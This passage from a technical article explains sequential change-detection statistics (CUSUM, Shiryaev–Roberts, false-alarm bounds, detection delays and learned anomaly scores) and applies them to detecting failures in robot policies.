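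Both bounds are lower than the true ARL. In the running example, A = 66 guarantees an ARL of at least 66, but the true value is 118 because R usually jumps well past the threshold. For CUSUM, h = 3 guarantees only 20, and the true value is again 118. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) shows how large CUSUM's gap can become with an extreme case in which every likelihood ratio equals 1. The sum then grows by 1 at each step and eventually crosses any threshold, while the maximum stays at 1. When the engineer knows the densities, simulation or a formula such as Siegmund's approximation gives a lower threshold with the desired ARL. Otherwise, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum because, at the same threshold, it never detects a change later than the maximum does.

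### A bound on early false alarms

The same process also gives a bound for a fixed number of steps. In nominal conditions R is never negative, and its expected next value is always higher than its current value, by exactly 1. For such a process, Doob's inequality limits the chance of reaching a level A at any time up to step t. The chance is at most the expected value at step t, divided by A. Since E[Rₜ] = t,

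P(τ ≤ t) ≤ t/A

CUSUM alarms no earlier, so it satisfies the same bound with e^h in place of A. An engineer who wants at most 5% of normal 200-step episodes to contain a false alarm can therefore set A to 4,000.

An ARL alone gives no such protection. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a rule that tosses a coin at step 1, then raises the alarm at once on heads or at step 7 on tails. Its ARL is 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first step, where the t/A bound with A = 4 would allow at most a quarter. A larger ARL doesn't rule this out. A rule that alarms at step 1 in 99% of runs and at step 99,901 in the rest has an ARL of 1,000 but would ruin almost every episode.

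But the t/A bound does not imply the full ARL guarantee. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that if a rule's false-alarm probability within m steps is at most m/1,000 for every m, its ARL is at least 500.5, only about half of 1,000. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule satisfies both guarantees in full because both follow from the inequality in step 4 of the proof.

Ramdas extends that inequality to runs whose length is not fixed in advance. If an observer uses the data to decide when to stop, the probability of a false alarm by then is at most the expected length of the run divided by A. The bound therefore applies to a robot whose episodes end when it finishes the task. If normal episodes last 150 steps on average and A is 4,000, at most 3.75% of them contain a false alarm. The likelihood ratio must still average 1 given everything the observer knows, so the decision to stop cannot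 use information that helps predict the next score. Ramdas proves the result for e-detectors, a class of statistics that includes R and also covers cases where the distributions are unknown.

### What a long average can hide

In 2008, Mei objected to the ARL as the standard measure of false alarms, partly because it can be large even when the risk of an early false alarm is substantial. The coin-tossing rule shows that this is possible, but it is not a practical monitor. Ramdas also constructs a rule that someone might use. The scores are normal with variance 1, and the rule compares the first score with a limit of 1.28 and all later scores with a limit of 2.36. The ARL is 100, yet 10% of nominal runs produce a false alarm at the first step.

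Such a rule is useful for catching a change that is already present when monitoring begins. If the mean has already risen by 1, the rule raises the alarm at the first score with probability 39%, compared with at most 9.2% for a rule that satisfies the t/A bound with A = 100. It is slightly slower for later changes, needing 11.5 scores on average where a constant limit with the same ARL needs 10.8. The drawback for a robot that restarts its monitor with every task is a 10% risk of a false alarm at the first score after each restart, which the ARL of 100 does not reflect. A head start for CUSUM makes a similar trade and has the same drawback.

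Plain CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts do not behave like this, which is the best reply to Mei's objection. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that with high constant thresholds their run lengths are close to geometric, meaning that the chance of a false alarm is nearly the same at every step. In nominal conditions the statistic keeps falling back to low values, and each rise from them is almost independent of the others, with the same small chance of crossing the threshold. The mean fully determines a geometric distribution, so the ARL does describe the whole false-alarm risk for these rules.

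Their simulations show that the geometric approximation is good at modest thresholds. A geometric distribution with a large mean has a standard deviation almost equal to its mean. In 100,000 nominal runs on exponentially distributed scores, CUSUM had a mean run length of 397.2 and a standard deviation of 396.8, while Shiryaev–Roberts had a mean of 399.5 and a standard deviation of 396.9.

The reply assumes that the nominal distribution is the same in every run. Mei studied cases where it isn't, and showed that when the nominal distribution is a mixture of several, a rule can have an infinite ARL and still detect changes after a finite delay. Suppose nine robots in a fleet of ten work in bright rooms, where the monitor has an ARL of a million steps, and the tenth works in a dim room, where its normal scores are higher and the ARL is 100. The average ARL over the fleet is 900,010 steps, but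 the tenth robot stops about every ten seconds. If its tasks last 200 steps, about 87% of them contain a false alarm.

For learned policies, I think this is the more serious form of the objection, because their normal scores are likely to differ between rooms and objects.

Neither constant thresholds nor a fleet-wide average protects against early false alarms. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) addresses them by requiring a linear bound like t/A as well as a long average run length (ARL), so that a rule cannot achieve a short delay merely by alarming often before the change.

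### Converting between units

When run lengths are close to geometric, the chance of a false alarm at each step is about 1/ARL. The chance of at least one in m steps is then

1 − (1 − 1/ARL)^m

With an ARL of 1,000 and episodes of 200 steps, the formula gives 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The next table applies it to a monitor that reads ten scores a second.

| ARL in steps | Average time to a false alarm | Chance in a 200-step episode | Chance in a day of continuous running |
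|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 3,900 | 6.5 minutes | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 36,000 | 1 hour | 0.6% | nearly 100% |
| 864,000 | 1 day | 0.02% | 63% |
| 28.7 million | 33 days | 0.0007% | 3% |

An average of one false alarm a day requires an ARL of 864,000, because a day contains that many scores. At that rate, 63% of days contain at least one false alarm, and some contain several. The last row gives the ARL that Yashchin's users would need for a 99% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a false alarm, which is about 100 times as long as the shift.

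The threshold h grows far more slowly than the ARL. By the e^h bound, h = 10.5 is enough to limit false alarms to an average of one an hour, and h = 13.7 is enough to limit them to one a day.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies the conversion to hospital patients after a heart attack. With A = 101, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule had an ARL of about 180 measurements, which implies a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements. Raising A to 674 lengthened the ARL to about 1,203 and cut the predicted chance to 5%. However, the rule raised an alarm within 60 measurements for 39% of surviving patients at the lower threshold and 23% at the higher one. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, but by less. A nominal model that understated ordinary variation would also produce more alarms than predicted, so an engineer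 who saw this on a robot would have to check the false-alarm rate on nominal data.

### The cost of almost never giving a false alarm

Bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm requires a different deposit rule for the savings account. Instead of depositing a new dollar at every step, the customer divides a single dollar among all possible change points. The deposit at step k is πₖ, with π₁ + π₂ + … = 1, and the customer holds the undeposited money in cash. In nominal conditions, the total, including the cash, does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, which extends Doob's to endless runs, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20 dollars.

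The deposits have to shrink over time, so the evidence for a late change builds on a smaller deposit. For the account to grow from πₖ, the deposit at time k, to 1/α takes log(1/α) + log(1/πₖ) nats of evidence. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses deposits that shrink only slightly faster than 1/k, which is about as slowly as they can shrink and still have a finite total. With these deposits, log(1/πₖ) is a little more than log k.

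*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses similar deposits, roughly 0.69/(k(log k)²) for large k. In the running example, where each score after the change supplies 0.5 nats on average, a rule with these deposits and α = 5% would need about 8 scores to detect a change at the first step, about 37 after an hour of normal running and about 58 after a year. Shiryaev–Roberts with A = 864,000 needs roughly 27 scores whenever the change comes. These figures simply divide the evidence required by the average evidence per score, but they show that the delay under the first rule grows slowly and without limit as the change comes later.

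No detection rule can avoid the penalty. The steps between t and 2t can be divided into t/d windows of d steps each. The false-alarm probabilities of these windows add up to at most α, so at least one window has a probability of αd/t or less. If the change comes at the start of that window, detecting it reliably before the window ends requires evidence that would be equally rare in nominal conditions. That is about log(t/(αd)) nats, and the window must be long enough to supply them. Liu and colleagues prove that for every large t, some change between t and 2t has an expected detection delay of order log(t/α)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even when both distributions are known. As Tartakovsky points out, the worst-case delay over all change times is therefore infinite.

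A rising threshold has the same effect as shrinking deposits. In *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) handle finite runs of unknown length with their version of CUSUM, whose threshold increases with the logarithm of time.

A poorly designed rule can add much more delay than the logarithm. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier detector with the same kind of guarantee on the running example's shift. Its median delay was 24 scores when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal scores. The detector's evidence for a shift falls throughout the nominal period and has to recover afterward, much like CUSUM without its reset. Their own detector makes a fresh start at every step. Across their simulated shifts, it was 2.0 to 4.2 times as fast as the earlier one after the longest nominal period.

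The strict guarantee can also make the mean detection delay infinite when the monitor does not know the nominal distribution in advance. Saha and Ramdas consider monitors for which the post-change distribution would count as nominal if it had been there from the start. Such a monitor must never raise an alarm on most streams from that distribution, so even after a real change there is some chance that it never raises one. Saha and Ramdas therefore bound the delay with high probability instead of bounding its mean.

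If the length of a task is known, the customer can divide the dollar evenly across its steps. In an episode of 200 steps, the customer deposits 1/200 of a dollar at each step. The invested balance is then R/200, which reaches 20 dollars exactly when R reaches 4,000, the threshold that Doob's inequality gave for a 5% false-alarm probability per episode.

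## How short the detection delay can be

For any given average run length (ARL), there is a shortest achievable detection delay, and both CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule come close to it. A rule's delay depends on when the change occurs and on the scores just before it, so comparing rules requires summarizing each rule's delays as a single number.

### Two ways to measure the worst delay

In the ten-score example, the CUSUM threshold was 3 nats and the statistic W was at zero when the change came at step 7. Six average post-change scores would raise W from zero to the threshold. If the change had come at step 4, right after the spike, W would have started at 2.1, and two average scores would have been enough.

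Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured the delay in the least favorable case. His criterion takes the worst change point and the worst history before it:

Lorden's delay = the largest value of E[τ − γ | X₁, …, Xᵧ₋₁], over all γ and all histories without an alarm

Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, kept the worst change point but averaged over the histories:

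Pollak's delay = the largest value of E[τ − γ | τ ≥ γ], over all γ

The worst history for CUSUM is any that leaves W at zero. Such histories exist for every change point, so the worst-history delay is the same wherever the change falls. The delay averaged over histories is shorter because W is often somewhat above zero. In the running example, with a high threshold and a late change, it is shorter by about one step.

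Yet CUSUM has the same value under Lorden's and Pollak's criteria. If the change comes at step 1, there is no history to average over and W is always zero, so Pollak's worst case is as bad as Lorden's. Veeravalli and Banerjee prove the same for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule when it starts from zero. An engineer can therefore estimate either criterion for these rules by simulating only changes at the first step.

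A head start makes a CUSUM worse by Lorden's criterion but can improve it by Pollak's. Knoth's software manual, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, lists Lucas and Crosier's figures for a two-sided CUSUM with a threshold of 4. A shift of one standard deviation that is present from the beginning takes an average of 8.38 scores to detect without a head start and 5.29 with one. Lorden's criterion uses the worst history, however, and a single very low score can cancel the head start. The worst-case delay is therefore still 8.38 scores, while the ARL with no shift falls from 168 to 149.

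Veeravalli and Banerjee consider Lorden's criterion somewhat pessimistic, but they describe a setting that justifies it, in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. If the adversary can see the scores, Lorden's criterion gives the worst average delay. If the adversary knows only how the rule performs in general, Pollak's criterion gives it. A robot has no adversary, but the timing of the change may still depend on the scores, because the policy chooses actions from the same observations that produce the scores, and those actions can bring on the change. Lorden's criterion allows for this dependence, while Pollak's does not.

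### The limit: log(ARL) divided by D

CUSUM with a threshold of h = log(ARL) meets the false-alarm requirement and detects a change after roughly log(ARL)/D scores, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The delay follows from the growth of W, which rises by D nats per score on average after the change.

No rule can do much better when the ARL is long. Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch a proof by Lai. Informally, suppose a rule reliably detects changes within m steps.

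1. Divide a nominal run into blocks of m steps. If the chance of a false alarm in each block, given none earlier, were above m/ARL, the first false alarm would come too soon on average. So in at least one block the chance is m/ARL or less.
2. Let the change come at the start of that block. By the end of the block, the scores carry about mD nats of evidence for a change. Nominal conditions produce such scores too, but only about e^(−mD) times as often. Since the rule almost always raises the alarm on them, its false-alarm probability in the block is at least about e^(−mD).
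3. Both statements can hold only if e^(−mD) is at most about m/ARL, which means that m is at least about (log(ARL) − log m)/D.

As the ARL grows, log m becomes negligible next to log(ARL), leaving

shortest delay ≈ log(ARL) / D

In the running example, D is 0.5 nats. One false alarm an hour means an ARL of 36,000 steps, whose logarithm is 10.5, so the delay is about 21 steps, or 2.1 seconds. One false alarm a day raises the logarithm to 13.7 and the delay to about 27 steps, so making false alarms 24 times rarer adds only about 0.6 seconds.

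The divergence has a much larger effect on the delay. If the mean rose by two standard deviations instead of one, D would be 2 and the hourly figure would fall from 21 steps to about 5. With a rise of half a standard deviation, it would be 84 steps. A score that separates the two conditions better will therefore usually shorten the delay more than a better stopping rule will. These figures also assume that the monitor computes the exact likelihood ratio, and a learned score that only approximates it adds delay.

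Lai's result also covers scores that depend on earlier ones. In that case, he uses the log-likelihood ratio of each score given the earlier scores, and the long-run average of these ratios replaces D. The limit holds only if this average converges to a constant after the change.

Simulations support the predicted increase in delay per nat. When Veeravalli and Banerjee made false alarms about 1,000 times less likely in their runs of Shiryaev's rule on the running example, the average delay rose from 13.9 to 27.6 steps, an increase of 2.0 steps per nat. The theory for this rule predicts 1/(D + |log(1 − ρ)|), which is 1.96 for their change probability of ρ = 0.01 per step. The prior contributes only 0.01 nats per step, compared with 0.5 from the scores, so knowing how often changes occur hardly speeds up detection here.

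The formula correctly gives the rate at which the delay grows, but not the exact delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a more precise version, in which the shortest possible delay is log(ARL)/D plus a constant that depends on the two distributions. In the running example the constant is negative, so a real rule can have a delay shorter than 21 steps.

### Which rule is optimal, and in what sense

The main optimality theorems all assume that the scores are independent and that the designer knows both densities. They compare only rules whose ARL is at least a required value. They differ in the measure of delay they use and in how close the rule gets to the minimum.

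Lorden proved the first of them. As the ARL grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay, as he defined it, to the smallest possible one approaches 1. This result is fairly weak, because a rule that always took five steps longer than the minimum would also satisfy it.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the need for a long ARL. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022), CUSUM has exactly the smallest Lorden delay among all rules that meet any given ARL requirement above 1, provided its threshold makes its ARL equal to the required value.

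Under this theorem, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any chart with the same ARL for the shift it is designed for, but another chart can be faster when the change is present from the start. Lucas and Crosier's head-start CUSUM detects such a change in 5.29 scores on average, whereas a plain CUSUM with the same ARL of 149 needs about 8.1. People often quote the theorem without limiting it to the worst case, as Bourazas does in his slides.

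The exact optimum for Pollak's criterion has been harder to find. Pollak started the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic at a random value instead of zero, drawn from the distribution that the statistic settles into after a long nominal run without an alarm. This makes the average delay the same whether the change comes at step 1 or later. He proved that the gap between this delay and the best possible one shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. For the ordinary rule, which starts from zero, the gap stays bounded but does not shrink to zero.

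Pollak's version is not exactly optimal. The question stayed open for more than two decades, until Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) gave a counterexample in *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution*. The worst delay over all change points can't be smaller than any weighted average of the delays. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky chose weights for which the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a fixed head start has the smallest possible average delay. If that rule also has the same delay at every change point, its worst delay equals its average, so no rule can have a smaller worst delay.

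They found that this happens when the scores follow an exponential distribution whose mean drops from 1 to ½, the head start is √(1 + A) − 1, and the required ARL is below about 2.22. With an ARL of 2, their formulas give an average of 1.316 scores to the alarm for the fixed head start and 1.333 for Pollak's random one. A false alarm every second score is too frequent for monitoring a robot, but this case still disproves the conjecture. It doesn't identify the best rule for longer ARLs. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that a well-chosen fixed head start also closes the gap as the ARL grows, and it is easier to use because the random start's distribution is hard to compute. *Minimax Optimality of Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Drift Change Detection* (2016) conjectures that such a rule is exactly optimal in continuous time for a related criterion, which allows fewer distributions for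 the time of the change than Pollak's worst case does.

The ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal for detecting a change that comes after many false alarms. The operator dismisses each false alarm and restarts the monitor from zero until a real change comes. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, call this the multi-cyclic formulation. The change is more likely to fall in a long run between alarms than in a short one. The probability that the current run is at step k when the change comes is P(τ ≥ k)/ARL, where P refers to nominal conditions. Averaging the detection delay over k with these probabilities as weights gives the expected delay for a change in the distant future.

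In *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, Pollak and Tartakovsky prove that the rule minimizes this average exactly for any required ARL. It does so because, as the limit of Shiryaev's rule, it gives all possible change points equal weight. The theorem suits a robot that runs for weeks with a false alarm every hour or so. It is less relevant to a robot whose false alarms end the task, because it accounts for false alarms only through the required ARL.

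CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts barely differ in practice. In the continuous-time version of the running example, which has simple formulas, CUSUM's worst average delay is 0.85 steps shorter than Shiryaev–Roberts's at the same long ARL. When the change comes long after the start, Shiryaev–Roberts is 0.15 steps faster. At ten scores a second, these differences are 0.085 and 0.015 seconds.

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters more when scores arrive slowly, as in Kang and Seo's off-road monitor, which produces two a second, or when the ARL is so short that the delay is only a few steps. In these cases, CUSUM is better if the robot may start in abnormal conditions. Otherwise, the choice should depend on other factors, such as CUSUM's estimate of when the change happened or the tighter false-alarm bound of Shiryaev–Roberts.

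### Siegmund's approximation

To set a threshold, an engineer needs actual run lengths rather than limits. For normally distributed scores with variance 1, Siegmund's approximation gives CUSUM's average run length both before and after a change:

average run ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

Here h is the threshold for the sum S = max(0, S + x − k), and Δ is the average of x − k. In nominal conditions Δ is −k, and after a shift of δ it is δ − k. If Δ is zero, the average run is b². The formula would be exact with b = h if the sum moved continuously. Adding 1.166 to h corrects for how far individual scores carry the sum past the threshold and past zero.

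In the running example, k is ½. With h = 5, b is 6.166. The formula gives 2(e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1), or about 938 scores, before the change and 2(e^−6.166 + 6.166 − 1), or 10.3, after it. The second figure includes the score at the change point, so it is one more than τ − γ.

| Threshold h | ARL in scores | Average time to a false alarm | Average scores to detect the change | log(ARL)/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
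| 3 | 119 | 12 seconds | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 338 | 34 seconds | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 938 | 94 seconds | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 32 minutes | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| 8.63 | 36,000 | 1 hour | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| 11.81 | 864,000 | 1 day | 24.0 | 27.3 |

Published values agree well with the table. For h = 5, the statistics package JMP computes an ARL of 465.44 and an average of 10.38 scores to detect the shift. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives an ARL of 465. Both ARLs are for a two-sided CUSUM, which runs one sum for upward shifts and another for downward shifts. The two sums together give false alarms twice as often as either alone, so the one-sided ARL is about 931, within 1% of Siegmund's 938. For h = 4, Knoth's manual gives a two-sided ARL of 168, which doubles to 336, compared with 338 in the table.

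Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, tested the approximation on 10,000 simulated runs for each setting. With k = ½ and an ARL of 500, the formula predicts a delay of 9.10 scores for a shift of one standard deviation, and the simulated averages were between 9.06 and 9.21. For large shifts, the error exceeds the 2% maximum they report. When the mean rose by 3.5 standard deviations, the formula gave 1.79 scores and the simulations about 2.05. The formula is least accurate when an alarm takes only one or two scores, because the jump past the threshold is then a large part of the total.

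Raising the threshold by one nat multiplies the ARL by about 2.7 and adds two scores to the delay. In the last three rows, the delay is 3.4 scores shorter than log(ARL)/D, mostly because CUSUM's true ARL is about 6.4 times the guaranteed e^h. A threshold of 8.63 therefore achieves an ARL that the guarantee would ensure only at a threshold of 10.5. The difference stays constant as the delay grows, so the ratio of the delay to log(ARL)/D slowly approaches 1.

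These delays apply only to the shift the monitor is designed to detect. With h = 8.63, a rise of half a standard deviation makes Δ zero, and detection takes b², or about 96 scores. This matters because the size of the shift is usually unknown.

### What an average delay leaves out

Individual delays vary widely around the average. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with an ARL of 500, the average of about 9 scores came with a standard deviation of about 5. For a monitor with one false alarm an hour, the continuous approximation behind Siegmund's formula gives a standard deviation of 7.6 around the average of 17.6. The distribution has a long right tail:

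| Time since the change | Probability that the alarm has come |
|---|---|
| 1 second (10 scores) | 13% |
| 1.5 seconds (15 scores) | 43% |
| 2 seconds (20 scores) | 70% |
| 3 seconds (30 scores) | 93% |

The monitor's average delay is below two seconds, but if a robot arm will hit something two seconds after a change, the monitor fails to warn in time in about 30% of cases. In their finite-horizon work, Huang and Veeravalli therefore replace the average with a latency, the number of steps within which the alarm comes with a chosen high probability. For a probability of 95%, this monitor's latency is about 32 steps, nearly twice its average delay.

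The table assumes that W is at zero when the change comes, so the delay is slightly shorter for a typical late change. It also assumes that the robot keeps running until the alarm. If an episode ends 15 scores after the change, the alarm comes before the end in only 43% of cases.

Short episodes also distort measured delays. An evaluation that averages only over detected changes leaves out the slow cases, because those episodes ended before the alarm. When a change occurs with 15 scores left, the monitor misses it more than half the time, and the alarms it does raise take about 11 scores on average instead of 17.6. A monitor can therefore appear faster on short tasks. Reporting the share of missed changes with the average delay avoids this mistake.

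The share of changes missed over a whole task follows from the average delay. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and the change is equally likely to come at any of them. An ARL of 3,900 keeps the false-alarm probability per episode at 5%, with a threshold of about 6.4 and an average detection delay of 13.2 scores. The monitor misses a change when fewer scores remain than detection takes, which has a probability of about (13.2 − 1)/200, or 6%. In a 60-step episode with the same false-alarm probability, the threshold can be lower and the average delay falls to 10.8 scores, but the monitor misses about 16% of changes.

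A different stopping rule would not recover most of these. Five scores after a change provide 2.5 nats of evidence on average. Nominal conditions produce that much evidence so often that any rule that raised an alarm on it would cause false alarms in more than 5% of episodes.

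## Replacing the likelihood ratio with a learned anomaly score

The delays derived so far apply when the densities f₀ and f₁ are known. Nobody can write down the density of a robot's camera images in normal conditions, let alone after an unforeseen change. Roboticists instead compute an anomaly score from the policy's inputs, outputs or internal activity. CUSUM still works with such a score, but detection usually takes longer. The added delay depends on how much of the available information the score keeps.

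### Scores from a learned policy

One common score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, that are similar for similar images. The monitor stores the features from successful rollouts and measures how far each new image's features lie from them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested three such scores on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When they changed the size of the objects, the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts, but all three scores raised a false alarm in every successful rollout. On another task, unfamiliar images were associated with failure, and a feature distance worked well.

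The Sentinel monitor measures disagreement between successive action plans. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out 8 and then plan again, so the second half of the old plan overlaps the first half of the new one. If the policy can pass an obstacle on either side, two randomly drawn plans may differ even though nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of plans each time and measures the distance between the distributions of the two batches. In the box task with altered objects, one version detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. On a physical robot pushing a chair, the plan comparison detected 8 of 10 failures and gave one false alarm in 10 successes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation, which compares single plans and divides the difference by the robot's speed. It needs heavy smoothing to detect failures well, because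 policies sometimes change their plans in successful rollouts too.

A third option is to train a network on successful and failed rollouts to predict the probability of failure, as in *VLA-Scope* (2026). Monitors with a model of the robot's dynamics can also use the model's residuals as scores.

Sentinel adds up its distances and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia uses the same sum for nearly all the competing scores, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the score. Unlike CUSUM, the sum never resets. Suppose the distance between successive plans normally averages 1 unit, a change doubles it, and the threshold is 110. After 20 normal plans, the total takes another 45 plans to reach the threshold, but after 80 it takes only 15. Early changes therefore take longest to detect, whereas CUSUM with a reference value of 1.5 would take about the same time in both cases.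 The plain sum makes calibration simple, though. It is always highest at the end of a rollout, so conformal prediction can set the threshold using only the final totals of successful rollouts.

### Why these scores are not likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares how well two distributions explain an observation, but feature distances and plan disagreements involve only the nominal distribution. A large distance suggests that an image would be rare in normal conditions. If it would be just as rare after the change, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the image is no evidence either way. The units of these scores are also arbitrary, so doubling every distance would double the apparent evidence without adding information.

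A failure probability compares two hypotheses about how the rollout will end, but a rollout can fail even in familiar conditions. Adding up these probabilities over time can also count the same evidence repeatedly. In one failed rollout with an altered layout, VLA-Scope's estimate rose from 47.8% to 65.4% in one step. If both figures were exact probabilities given everything seen so far, the new observation would have contributed only the change in log-odds, 0.72 nats. A monitor that added the full log-odds at every step would count the earlier observations again each time.

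### CUSUM with a general score

Let Y be the anomaly score minus the reference value k. CUSUM needs only that Y is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. For now, we assume that scores at different steps are independent, because dependence changes the results.

The score must average strictly below zero before the change. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which concerns radio signals, describes an approximate log-likelihood ratio that averages zero before the change. CUSUM can then drift up to the threshold by chance. For a normally distributed score with mean 0, variance 1 and h = 8.63, Siegmund's approximation gives a false alarm every 96 scores on average, compared with one every 36,000 for the exact log-likelihood ratio in the running example at the same threshold.

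How quickly the ARL grows with the threshold depends on a single number, w. In nominal conditions, consider the average of exp(sY) as s increases from zero. It starts at 1 and falls at first, because Y is negative on average. Later it rises again, because the occasional positive values of Y come to dominate. The exponent w is the positive value of s at which the average returns to 1:

E₀[exp(wY)] = 1

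E₀ and E₁ are expected values before and after the change. If Y is the exact log-likelihood ratio, w is 1, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 before the change. For any other score, exp(wY) can replace the likelihood ratio in the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Because exp(wY) also averages 1 before the change, the earlier proof still applies, and CUSUM's ARL is at least e^(wh). The same substitution lets the Shiryaev–Roberts rule use a general score.

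After the change, the sum rises by E₁[Y] per step on average, so it takes about h/E₁[Y] steps to reach the threshold. Setting h to log(ARL)/w gives

delay ≈ log(ARL) / I, with I = w E₁[Y]

The quantity I is the score's information rate, in nats per step. Adibi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection with Diffusion-Integrated Scores* that, for large h, log(ARL) is within a constant of wh and the delay is within a constant of h/E₁[Y].

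They also point out that a negative average does not guarantee that w exists. If a score has heavy tails, exp(sY) may have an infinite average for every positive s. False alarms are then likely to come from a single extreme score, and raising the threshold lengthens the ARL far more slowly than it would if w existed. Capping the score solves this problem, as long as Y still has a positive average after the change point.

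### How much information a score can keep

No score can have an information rate above D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, derives this from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which holds for any function F of the observation with a finite E₀[exp(F)]:

E₁[F] − log E₀[exp(F)] ≤ D

With F = wY, the expected value inside the logarithm is 1. The logarithm is then zero, which leaves I ≤ D. The formula has a short proof in this case:

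1. Define g(x) = f₀(x) exp(wY(x)). It is never negative, and its integral is E₀[exp(wY)] = 1, so g is a probability density.
2. By this definition, wY = log(g/f₀). The score is therefore the exact log-likelihood ratio, up to scale, for a change from f₀ to g.
3. Averaging over the real post-change distribution gives I = E₁[log(g/f₀)] = E₁[log(f₁/f₀)] − E₁[log(f₁/g)] = D − D(f₁‖g).
4. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so I is at most D. The two are equal only if g = f₁, which means that wY is the log-likelihood ratio.

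Every usable score is thus ideal for some change, though perhaps not for the one that happens. The reference value k also affects the rate I. In the running example, Y = x − k has w = 2k and I = 2k(1 − k). The rate equals D, 0.5 nats, at k = 0.5, but it is only 0.375, a quarter less, at k = 0.25 or 0.75, even though the underlying score is perfect.

Noise also reduces the rate. Suppose a network reproduces the score in the running example but adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The mean still rises from 0 to 1, but the variance is now 2. For normally distributed scores with the reference value halfway between the two means, Itkin gives I = 2m²/σ², where m is half the difference between the means and σ² is the variance before the change. With m = 0.5 and σ² = 2, I is 0.25 nats, half of D. The thresholds and delays below come from Siegmund's approximation, for an average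 of one false alarm an hour:

| | Exact score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent w | 1 | 0.5 |
| Information rate I | 0.5 nats | 0.25 nats |
| Threshold h | 8.63 | 16.6 |
| Average scores to detect the change | 17.6 | 32.4 |

An engineer who mistook the noisy score for a log-likelihood ratio and kept the threshold at 8.63 would get a false alarm every 66 seconds. Multiplying the score by w would put it in the right units and prevent this mistake, but it would not shorten the delay, because rescaling does not change I (halving Y, for example, doubles w).

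### Training a classifier to estimate the ratio

A network can learn the log-likelihood ratio from data recorded before and after a change, without learning either density. The engineer labels nominal observations 0 and changed ones 1, then trains a classifier on them. In the running example, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each would put the probability that a score of 1.5 came from after the change at 73%. That corresponds to odds of 2.72 to 1, which is the likelihood ratio of that score.

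Gong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection*, show why this works for the logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong classifications. If the network's output for observation x is φ, that observation adds

f₀(x) log(1 + e^φ) + f₁(x) log(1 + e^(−φ))

to the average loss. The slope of this expression with respect to φ is zero when e^φ = f₁(x)/f₀(x), so the output with the lowest loss is the log-likelihood ratio.

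Unequal amounts of data shift the output. With ten nominal observations for every changed one, the ideal output is lower by log 10, or 2.3. In the running example, this would lower its average after the change from 0.5 to −1.8, so CUSUM would hardly ever rise above zero. Adding 2.3 back to every output corrects this.

The neural CUSUM of Gong and colleagues does not require examples of the change in advance. Its network keeps training during monitoring, with recent observations labeled 1 and stored nominal observations labeled 0. There is no difference between the two groups to learn until a change occurs. The network then begins to learn one, and the method measures it on recent observations held out of training. The CUSUM increment is the network's average output on these held-out observations, minus its average output on nominal ones and a small constant.

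Gong and colleagues compared neural CUSUM with six other practical methods on ten simulated changes in 100-dimensional data, all at an average run length (ARL) of 5,000. It was the fastest of these in nine cases, but CUSUM with the exact likelihood ratio was faster still. In six of the ten cases, exact CUSUM needed about one observation, while neural CUSUM needed between 223 and 902. Neural CUSUM's window holds 200 observations, and the network can't learn the change until enough post-change data have entered the window. At ten observations a second, 223 observations take about 22 seconds, which is longer than a 200-step task. Gong and colleagues add that it is hard in practice to ensure a trained network converges to the true likelihood ratio.

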